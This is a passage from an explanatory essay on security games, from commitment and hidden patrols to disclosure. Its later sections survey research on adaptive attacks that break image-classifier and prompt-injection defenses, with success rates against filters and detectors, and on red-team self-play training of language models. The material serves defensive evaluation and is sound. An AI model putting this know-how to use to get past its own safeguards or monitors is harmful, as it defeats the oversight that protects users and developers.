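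An attacker may also have to spend time or money to observe the defender. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) reports that if observation takes even a little of either, commitment loses its value in many standard games, including models of competition between firms. A follower who is sure what he will see has no reason to spend anything on looking, so the leader is not observed and has no reason to keep her commitment.

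Randomizing can also preserve the value of commitment in Conitzer's game, as it can when observation is noisy. Suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by c, and the leader plays down with probability 1 − c. The follower then averages 1 − c whether he looks and matches her action or goes right without looking. If he looks half the time and otherwise goes right, she gets 2 from either action, so neither can gain by changing strategy. By this calculation, she keeps the full value of committing to down, although "up, left" without looking is also an equilibrium.

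### Hidden patrols

A burglar may see uniformed guards and miss the ones in plain clothes. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, asked more generally what a defender should do if an attacker can observe only some aspects of her actions. Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, let the defender choose how many of her guards to show, though she can't pretend to have more than she has.

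In one example, a police station protects three districts and has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. An attacker who meets no patrol gains 12 in district A or B, or 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. If he meets a patrol, both sides get 0.

Suppose first that the attacker knows how many patrols there are and the odds of finding one in each district. With one patrol, the police divide its time equally between A and B and expect to lose 6. With two, they cover A and B each seven-eighths of the time and C a quarter of the time. He then expects to gain 1.5 from attacking any of the three districts, so the police expect to lose 1.5.

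Suppose the police always hide the second patrol. On two-patrol days they cover A and B all the time and leave C open. The attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell the two kinds of day apart, so A and B are each worth 3 to him on average. He therefore ignores C, where he would get only 2. The police still lose 6 on one-patrol days but nothing on two-patrol days.

The attacker in this model knows that the police hide a patrol on half of all days, but not on which ones. The plan also depends on there being enough one-patrol days. If fewer than a third of days were one-patrol days, A and B would be worth less than 2 to him on average, and he would go to the open district.

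A change in one payoff reverses the result. Suppose the police gain 8 if they catch the attacker in C. If they show both patrols and he breaks the tie in their favor, he goes to C, where he meets a patrol a quarter of the time. The police then expect to gain 0.5 on two-patrol days, compared with 0 if they hide the second patrol. They now want to influence where he goes, which requires letting him see their odds.

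Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, a defender who can hide guards does at least as well as one who commits publicly, however many guards she has. Committing publicly gives her no advantage in those games, and an attacker who doesn't know the number of guards may choose badly. Outside zero-sum games, secrecy can be worse. If the number of guards varies too little to change which targets attract the attacker, there is an equilibrium with hidden guards in which the defender does no better than with public commitment.

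Guo and colleagues also generated random games in which a parameter ω sets how opposed the two sides' payoffs are. At ω = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at ω = 1 the game is zero-sum. Secrecy did better than public commitment on average only when ω was above about 0.93. Guo and colleagues think most security problems are close enough to zero-sum for this to explain why police use plain clothes. But a threshold so close to 1 could equally support public commitment, because some attackers, such as thieves who want cash, don't value targets by the damage they cause. Because the payoffs were random, the threshold is also a poor guide to any particular police force.

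### Revealing part of the draw

A defender can also gain by telling an attacker something about the action she has drawn. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues give an example with air marshals in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. The example works for any number of flights, and with 20 the defender has nine marshals. If the attacker targets an unguarded flight, he gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If he targets a guarded flight, he loses 1 and she gains 1. He can also stay at home, in which case both get 0.

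Without signals, the defender does best by guarding each flight 45 percent of the time. An attack is then worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 to the attacker, so he attacks, and the defender expects to lose 0.65. One more marshal would make him indifferent between attacking and staying home.

Now suppose the captain can announce that a marshal is on board. The captain does this on every guarded flight and on 45 of every 55 unguarded ones. Passengers therefore hear the announcement on 90 percent of flights, and it is true half the time. An attacker who hears it expects to gain nothing from an attack, so he gives up if he breaks the tie in the defender's favor. If he doesn't hear it, he knows the flight is unguarded and attacks. The defender loses 2 on 10 percent of flights, or 0.20 on average, instead of 0.65. The attacker still expects to gain 0.10.

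When an attack is worthwhile for him without signals, such announcements help the defender if:

her gain from catching him / her loss from a successful attack < his loss if caught / his gain from a successful attack

In the example, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1. The two sides are equal in a zero-sum game, so signals don't help there. When signals do help, they prevent attacks that are bad on average for both the defender and the attacker. Xu and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which an attacker would rather stay away but the defender badly wants to catch him. She can then use signals to lure him to a target that matters little to her.

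The defender has to resist making the announcement on every flight, because the attacker would then learn nothing from it and would attack as before. He must also have no other way to tell whether a marshal is on board. The attacker in the model knows exactly how often the captain lies, which a real attacker would struggle to learn from a few flights.

### When protection shows what is valuable

So far, the attacker has known what each target is worth. If he doesn't, the defender may reveal a target's value by protecting it. Xu and colleagues mention this as a common argument for caution about adding defenses.

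In another fictitious example, a company sends out two identical vans, one with goods worth 10 and one empty, and a thief can rob one of them. Without an escort, the thief picks at random and the company expects to lose 5. An escort would stop 40 percent of robberies. But if the company visibly escorts the full van, the thief knows which one to rob, and the expected loss rises to 6. If the escort is hidden in the full van, the thief has to guess again, and the expected loss is 3.

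The company could try to deceive the thief by escorting the empty van. This works once, but if the company does it every time, a thief who knows its habits robs the other van and gets the full 10. With a visible escort, the company does best by escorting the full van five times in eight. The thief then gets 3.75 on average from robbing either van, so the company does better than with no escort but worse than with a hidden one.

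Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier argue in *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (2010) that a defender might prefer secrecy or deception to openness because she knows something the attacker doesn't, such as how much she values a target. Guo and colleagues describe a related model, published by Zhuang and Bier in 2011, in which the defender's real protection is hidden and she sends a signal that may mislead the attacker about what kind of defender she is. She always sends the same signal in the same circumstances, whereas the defender in Guo and colleagues' own model can choose her signals at random, as the company with the vans does.

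### Public odds and a secret draw

Information leakage games, in which the attacker wants to learn a secret, show most clearly why a defender should hide a random choice from the attacker. In the earlier case of Don and Alice, a hidden choice between two programs halved what Alice gained from the answer. Alvim and colleagues also give a case in which a hidden choice removes the attacker's gain completely.

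Don's secret is again 0 or 1, with equal probability, and Alice supplies a 0 or a 1. One program returns 0 if the two numbers match and 1 if they don't, and the other does the reverse. If Alice knows which program is running, she can always work out Don's secret from the answer. If Don picks the program with a fair coin and doesn't tell Alice which one he picked, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever his secret is. Alice then guesses the secret correctly half the time, as she would without the answer.

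In an ordinary game, a random mix of two plans that each lose 1 against every attack also loses 1. Here the mix does better than either plan, whatever number Alice supplies, because she can't interpret the answer without knowing which plan was drawn.

The timing matters too. In another example, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, calculate an attacker's chance of guessing a secret when each side plays as well as it can:

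| When the attacker learns which program is running | Chance of guessing the secret | How often the defender picks the first program |
|---|---|---|
| Before he acts | 1 | Any odds do equally well |
| After he acts, but before he interprets the answer | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Never | 5/7 | 4/7 |

A defender who wrongly believes that her draw is hidden therefore loses the benefit of secrecy and also uses the wrong odds. This could easily happen, since an attacker may be able to identify a program from its running time.

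Don's coin is in effect the key of a very small cipher. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. This does not apply to the key, which Kerckhoffs wanted the correspondents to be able to remember without notes and change whenever they liked.

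Claude Shannon stated the assumption mathematically in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows the full set of possible encryptions and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender has drawn. Shannon considered this pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, because enemies eventually find out how a system works.

Knowledge is divided in the same way in a Stackelberg commitment to a mixed strategy, where the attacker knows the probabilities but not which action the defender has drawn. The hidden patrols are another example.

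| | What the attacker may know | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | The method and the probability of each key | The key in use |
| Guard at one of two sites | The sites and the odds | Where the guard is tonight |
| Police with a hidden patrol | How often there is a second patrol, and that the police hide it | Whether there is one today |

But the principle gives a guard much less protection than a cipher. A modern cipher may have 2^128 possible keys, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one, whereas an intruder guessing between two equal sites is right half the time. Shannon's sender can tolerate an enemy who knows the odds, but the leader in Conitzer's game needs the follower to know them. The air marshals' announcements show that outside zero-sum games, a defender may even gain by deliberately revealing part of the draw.

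### When publishing a defense helps

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to remain safe if its design becomes known, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the design. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire compared how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, who may use the information to find flaws, repair them or protect their own systems.

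| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh both effects, and perhaps tell only trusted defenders |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain: publishing makes little difference to security | Military: keep it secret |

A country that announces the route of its troopships helps the enemy and gets little in return. But designers who publish a cipher may learn of a weakness from outside experts before anyone relies on the cipher.

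Swire argued that secrecy usually works less well for computers than for physical sites. A hidden defense is most useful against the first attack. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first raider, but the others can walk around it. After the first attack, the value of hiding a defense depends on how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender changes the defense in the meantime. Someone attacking widely sold software can buy a copy and test it in private as often as he likes.

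If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a hidden defense and attackers share what they find, the defense has about a 60 percent chance of still being secret after 10 attempts and about a 0.6 percent chance after 100.

Swire's model identifies what a defender should estimate but doesn't supply the estimates, and people can disagree about which box a given defense belongs in. Disclosure helps defenders only if somebody examines what they publish and the defenders can act on the findings. If they can't repair a flaw, publishing it mainly helps attackers.

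How easily a defender can replace a secret also matters. The owner of a cipher can change the key in moments, and the old key won't open new messages. A bank that relies on burglars not knowing about a weak wall has to rebuild the wall once one of them finds out.

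## Fixed attack lists and adaptive attacks in tests of AI defenses

Publishing a defense helps its developer only if somebody tests it well enough to find its flaws. An AI defense often looks strong against a fixed set of attacks but weak against adaptive ones.

### What a list can show

Let A be the list of attacks and U the set of all inputs an attacker could send. Every attack in A is also in U, so for any defense x:

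max over y in A of L(x, y) ≤ max over y in U of L(x, y)

Scoring errors aside, a static test can therefore understate the worst case but not overstate it. The same is true of an adaptive test, because it also tries only some members of U. But an adaptive test uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, so it usually gets closer to the true worst case. If the tester starts the adaptive search with the attacks in A, its estimate will be at least as close as the static test's.

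The gap between the two results grows if the developer also uses the list to build the defense. Suppose a company has ten doors with weak locks and puts strong locks on the three where its records show past break-ins. A tester who tries only those three doors got in every time before the change and never does after it. A burglar who tries all ten can still get in through the other seven.

A fixed list also makes the attacker move first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train a new model against them. A good score against a fixed list therefore shows how well a defense works when the attacker has to choose first, but the developer of a public model needs to know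 how well it works when the attacker can see the defense before choosing.

### Small changes to images

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used adversarial training against an attacker who may change every pixel of a picture, but each by no more than a fixed amount. Adversarial training fits the classifier to the worst change in this permitted set, called a ball, but nobody can compute that change exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Their program repeatedly moves in a direction that raises the loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures, and the final losses were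 all similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but accepted that rare, more damaging changes might exist. Their classifier got 46 percent of CIFAR10 images right under the strongest attacks they tried.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers draw their images from scratch, so they have no original picture to stay close to. The ball is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually changes the pixel values so much that the result lies outside the ball.

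Most defenses failed even against attackers who stayed inside the ball. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference, all of which had been claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Harmful changes still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Using searches that worked around this problem, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven to 9 percent or less and partly broke the other. The defense of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47 percent, in line with the figure they had reported.

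*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had been tested this way, they reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. Their attacks used known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defense. An attack is adaptive only relative to the defense it was designed for, so running it unchanged against another defense is a static test.

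Athalye and colleagues had also listed five warning signs of useless gradients. One is that an attacker with less information does better than one with more. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can show none of the five signs and still depend on useless gradients.

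Image researchers now widely accept AutoAttack, a test that combines four attack methods, but they still use it with a fixed ball. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust classifiers from a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, including 98 for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. AutoAttack lets researchers compare classifiers, but Gilmer and colleagues' objection to the ball still applies.

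Language models have no agreed equivalent of the ball. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper on machine-learning security, argues that progress was slow even on defending against small changes to images, and that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Unlike a classifier, a general-purpose model has no single task for its developer to secure.

### Twelve defenses for language models

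Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many developers of defenses for language models went back to testing them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general attack programs given little computing power. The team tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

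Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters; its answers and the probabilities behind them; and its answers alone.

They also used four families of attack. The first uses gradients, which are much less reliable for text than for images because changing a word can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model on the score each attempt receives. In the third, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth uses human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work.

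| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
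| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every test for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The search succeeded against MELON 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the defense worked, and 76 percent of the time without that knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defenses with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection. Repeating the search for the worst attack during training, as Mądry and colleagues did, protected the classifiers, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

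The sharpest contrast between static and adaptive tests is for Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95 percent. The tests used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent may come across a prompt injection. The full results show how much the contrast depends on the underlying model:

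| Model | No defense, static / adaptive | Spotlighting, static / adaptive | Prompt Sandwiching, static / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

The 1 percent figure comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist prompt injection. Even without Spotlighting, static attacks worked on it only 5 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28 percent of static attacks got past Spotlighting, so the static test alone clearly showed that Spotlighting could fail.

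The static test could not show whether a defense helped GPT-5 Mini, because its attacks succeeded in 0 percent of cases with or without one. The adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases without a defense and 47 percent with Spotlighting. This difference suggests that Spotlighting made GPT-5 Mini harder to attack, at least within the limit of 800 attempts, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defenses based on extra instructions add no robustness. The evidence is weak because separate runs of the search vary a lot, and Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would break GPT-5 Mini too.

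Some filters also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of them without a defense, but only 39 percent with Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard's better result against attacks may therefore come partly from blocking too much.

As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

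However, most individual submissions failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. That drop matters to a developer who faces a few casual attackers, but much less to one who faces hundreds if a single success is enough. The rates also depend on who submits attacks and what they submit. For example, against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24 percent of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9 percent without it, though the filter probably did not help the attackers.

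Nasr and colleagues left out one promising kind of defense, used by systems such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios they chose, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. This defense makes U(x) smaller instead of trying to recognize each attack. But it suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

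### Strength and adaptation

An adaptive attack may succeed because it is tailored to the defense or because the attacker put more effort into it. Nasr and colleagues compared a standard attack with an intensive search, so the attacks differed in both tailoring and effort.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison by testing eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Half of the 100 test cases were attempts to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and half were attempts to steal private data. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense tried on each agent.

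Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defenses with attacks that a program had optimized against the undefended agent. One defense, perplexity filtering, blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because optimized attacks often look like gibberish. The other rewords outside text before it reaches the agent.

| Defense | Agent | Attack optimized without regard to the defense | Attack optimized against the defense |
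|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filtering | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacks in both columns were optimized, so most of the difference probably comes from adapting the attack to the defense. A third defense, a trained detector, flagged 61 percent of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1 percent of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10 percent on Llama.

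These attackers had full access to the agent and the defense, which outsiders rarely have. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, and a combination might be stronger. Both models were small, even for 2025.

Jain and colleagues used much stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as both attackers and defenders in their multi-round tests. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the success rate over 15 rounds is 7.9 to 16.8 percent, slightly lower than in the conference version. To separate learning from repetition, they compared two kinds of attacker on three of the 21 scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while one that also had 15 attempts but no record of them succeeded in none of 36. The samples are small, but on those three scenarios the attacker clearly benefited from learning.

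Jain and colleagues also turned adaptive attacks into static ones by saving the messages from 62 successful attacks and replaying each set three times against each of the three models. The replays worked in 67 percent of trials against the model the attacker had originally faced, but in only 12 percent against the other two. An attack list collected on one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is. Transfer also varied by direction, with attacks found on GPT-5.4 working on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials and attacks found on Gemini working on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

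An adaptive test can also show that a defense helps. In six of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. The attacker's success rate fell from 41 to 26 percent. In two scenarios where the attacker invents a false authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 cases to none. In a scenario where the defender has to keep a password secret, successes stayed at 18 of 45. The paragraph seems to address one weakness but not another, which the overall rate would not have shown.

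### Budgets, comparisons and failed attacks

Adaptive tests may assume an unrealistically strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they tested filters, their search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider may not see.

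The objection is weaker where attacks succeeded quickly. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 attempts, about the same as without a defense. Against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the median was 110 attempts, compared with 58 without MELON, and more searches failed. A developer could learn more from the success rates after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts than from a single final rate. Which rate matters most depends on how many attempts real attackers can make.

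Percentages make comparisons between defenses look more reliable than they are. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results do not rank the defenses, because they tested each one the way its original paper did. An attack on StruQ, for example, only had to make the model produce a chosen phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to obtain harmful content. Even within one benchmark, the rules can change the result greatly. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, 57 percent of attacks succeeded when the defender started afresh each round, but only 31 percent did when it remembered the earlier rounds. Starting afresh is the right assumption if attackers can open a new conversation whenever they like.

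A failed adaptive attack is hard to interpret because the tester may have been unskilled, stopped too early or used an attacking model that refused to write certain attacks. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that there is no way in, while an attacker has to find only one. In an open contest that Jain and colleagues ran on a single model, the success rates of the entrants' attack programs differed by 23 percentage points. A developer who had tested only against the weakest program would have greatly overestimated how well the model resisted attack.

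Testers can at least check that their attack works in cases where it should succeed. Athalye and colleagues recommend removing the limit on changes to a picture, since an attack should then fool any classifier every time. If it succeeds less than 100 percent of the time, the attack is flawed. For a language model, a tester could first check that the attack works without the defense. Failed attacks are also stronger evidence that a defense works when independent experts have tried hard to break it, as they did with the classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

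Static sets are still useful for finding regressions, which are old weaknesses that return when a developer changes a model. They take little effort to run, and every version faces the same inputs. Any attack that succeeds reveals a real weakness, though it proves little if they all fail. One run of each attack may not be enough, because a third of Jain and colleagues' replays failed even against the same model. If each try independently has a 67 percent chance of working, a tester will miss the attack 33 percent of the time with one try and about 4 percent of the time with three.

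Developers have good reason to rerun a fixed list of attacks regularly, since a defense that once blocked them may no longer do so. To find weaknesses the list doesn't cover, they need a tester who is free to try other attacks.

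## Training language models as attacker and defender

A developer can train a language model to keep trying new attacks while training the defended model to resist them. Several research groups describe this joint training as a game, and some derive a safety guarantee from the game's equilibrium.

### One round of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single model play both sides. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has five steps:

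1. The training program picks a seed, which is a plainly worded request. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The others only resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious, while keeping the request's purpose.
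3. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A second model, the judge, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The program converts these verdicts into rewards and adjusts the model, so that in each role it becomes more likely to write text that earns a high reward.

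The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could earn the full reward for both by refusing everything. The attacker gets the same amounts with the opposite sign. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the seed's purpose, and both roles earn one for using the right format, so the training game is not exactly zero-sum.

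*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model for both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, which for choosing strategies is the same as zero-sum. The program also stores and repeats cases in which either role did badly, prioritizing those with the lowest rewards and those it has rarely repeated. All 5,000 training goals are harmful and the reward measures only safety, so a model that refused every request would earn the full defense reward.

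A model that plays both attacker and defender can't raise its total reward if the two rewards have equal weight. It can learn only if the program credits each reward to the text written in that role. Another objection, from Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, is that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, add that opposite goals pull the same parameters in conflicting directions. Both groups train separate attacker and defender models.

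### Winning with gibberish

Paulus and colleagues also reject opposed rewards. In their game, AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. An attacker whose reward is the reverse of the defender's can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so the defender won't become robust.

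They therefore swap the rewards for the two kinds of request instead of reversing them. The attacker wins on a harmful seed if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed if the defender deflects. To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The table shows the difference for a harmful seed, with made-up numbers.

| Defender's answer to a harmful request | Defender's reward | Opposed attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
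|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The harmful content | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker whose reward is the opposite of the defender's gains as much when the defender outputs gibberish as when it outputs harmful content. The AdvGame attacker gains only from the harmful content, like a person who wants a forbidden answer. Its game with the defender isn't zero-sum, because replacing a safe answer with gibberish hurts the defender without helping the attacker.

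The real AdvGame judge compares answers instead of scoring them, because Paulus and colleagues think language models are better at comparing. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then uses those two answers to decide which version was the better attack. The program generates the attacks and answers with a running average of recent versions of each model, which makes training steadier.

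Image researchers had met a related problem. Adversarial training is zero-sum if both sides care only about the classifier's error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But a program that improves a classifier in small steps can't use an error that jumps from 0 to 1, so developers substitute a smooth loss that, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this substitution works only for the defender. Making the loss small also makes the error small, but an attacker who makes the loss large may cause no error.

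Suppose a classifier chooses among ten classes, and an attacker can change a picture in one of two ways. The first change leaves the right class with a probability of 11 percent, one wrong class with 9 percent and the others with 10 percent each, so the classifier is still right. The second leaves the right class with 49 percent and a wrong one with 51 percent, so the classifier is wrong. The usual substitute is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. With logarithms to base 2, which keep it from falling below the error, it is 3.18 after the first change and 1.03 after the second. An attacker who maximizes it chooses the first change and misses the attack that works. (The numbers are a new calculation based on an example from Robey and colleagues.)

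Their solution is to have the attacker maximize a separate quantity, a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. The classifier is wrong when this difference is positive. The defender keeps the smooth loss, so the two sides no longer optimize opposite quantities, though their underlying aims are still opposed. In AdvGame, by contrast, the aims themselves differ.

On CIFAR-10, this method's best accuracy against one strong attack was 45.2 percent, about the same as the 45.9 percent reached by standard adversarial training. By the end of training, the standard method had fallen to 39.5 percent, while this method was still at 45.0 percent. Its main benefit was therefore more stable training.

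### Safety and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Each cell gives Qwen's percentage first, then Llama's. The first three rows use fixed lists of attacks. In the next two, a judge compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with those of another model. The last row uses harmless requests worded like attacks.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
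|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 31.6 / 25.0 | 16.8 / 14.9 | 4.7 / 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 69.6 / 58.6 | 41.1 / 11.5 | 8.5 / 6.4 |
| DAN, attack success | 36.3 / 49.3 | 36.3 / 32.3 | 10.3 / 42.0 |
| Arena-Hard, usefulness | 55.5 / 33.6 | 52.2 / 13.6 | 61.3 / 41.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, usefulness | 29.9 / 29.9 | 28.6 / 13.1 | 27.6 / 32.8 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 / 98.8 | 98.4 / 72.8 | 94.4 / 69.9 |

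AdvGame made both models much safer on most of these lists and largely preserved their usefulness, whereas Self-RedTeam made Llama much less useful. But the Llama model trained with AdvGame failed to answer about 30 percent of the harmless requests in the last row. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama.

These results don't show that the swapped rewards caused AdvGame's lower attack success rate. One version of AdvGame had swapped rewards and separate models but used scores and a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. HarmBench attacks succeeded against it 14.9 percent of the time, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8 percent. In the main version, replacing comparisons with scores raised the rate from 4.7 to 14.1 percent, and removing the running average raised it to 19.9 percent. No two of these systems differ only in the attacker's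 rewards.

Opposed rewards also worked well for Wen and colleagues, who used them for everything except the attacker's format. On WildGuardTest, another list of attacks, their method cut the attacks' success rate against the same Qwen model from 36.5 to 2.3 percent, while AdvGame cut it from 38.6 to 1.2 percent. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that gibberish doesn't have to ruin a game with opposed rewards.

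### Who moves first?

In Wen and colleagues' game, the attacker moves first and the defender replies. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, make the defender the leader in every round, although they also start the conversation with the attacker's query. Both papers describe alternating prompts and answers, but Wen and colleagues pair each prompt with the answer that follows it, while Han and Zhu pair each answer with the attacker's next prompt.

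The second division shows how an answer can help the attacker later. In an example from Han and Zhu, a model declines a role-play request but offers a safer tip, and the attacker builds the next request on that tip. A flat refusal would have ended the conversation. But their payoffs count only jailbreaks, so a defender that refused every request would also be playing optimally.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader is the player who commits to a strategy first. A developer who releases a model commits to a policy, a rule that assigns an answer (or probabilities for several answers) to every possible prompt. Attackers can then study the model and look for weak points, so the developer leads even though the attacker sends the first message. During joint training, neither side leads in this sense because each model keeps adapting to the other.

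If the game is zero-sum and the developer can choose any policy at all, both orders give the same result. Let x(y) be the policy's answer to prompt y, and let a be a single answer. Then:

min over x of max over y of L(x(y), y) = max over y of min over a of L(a, y)

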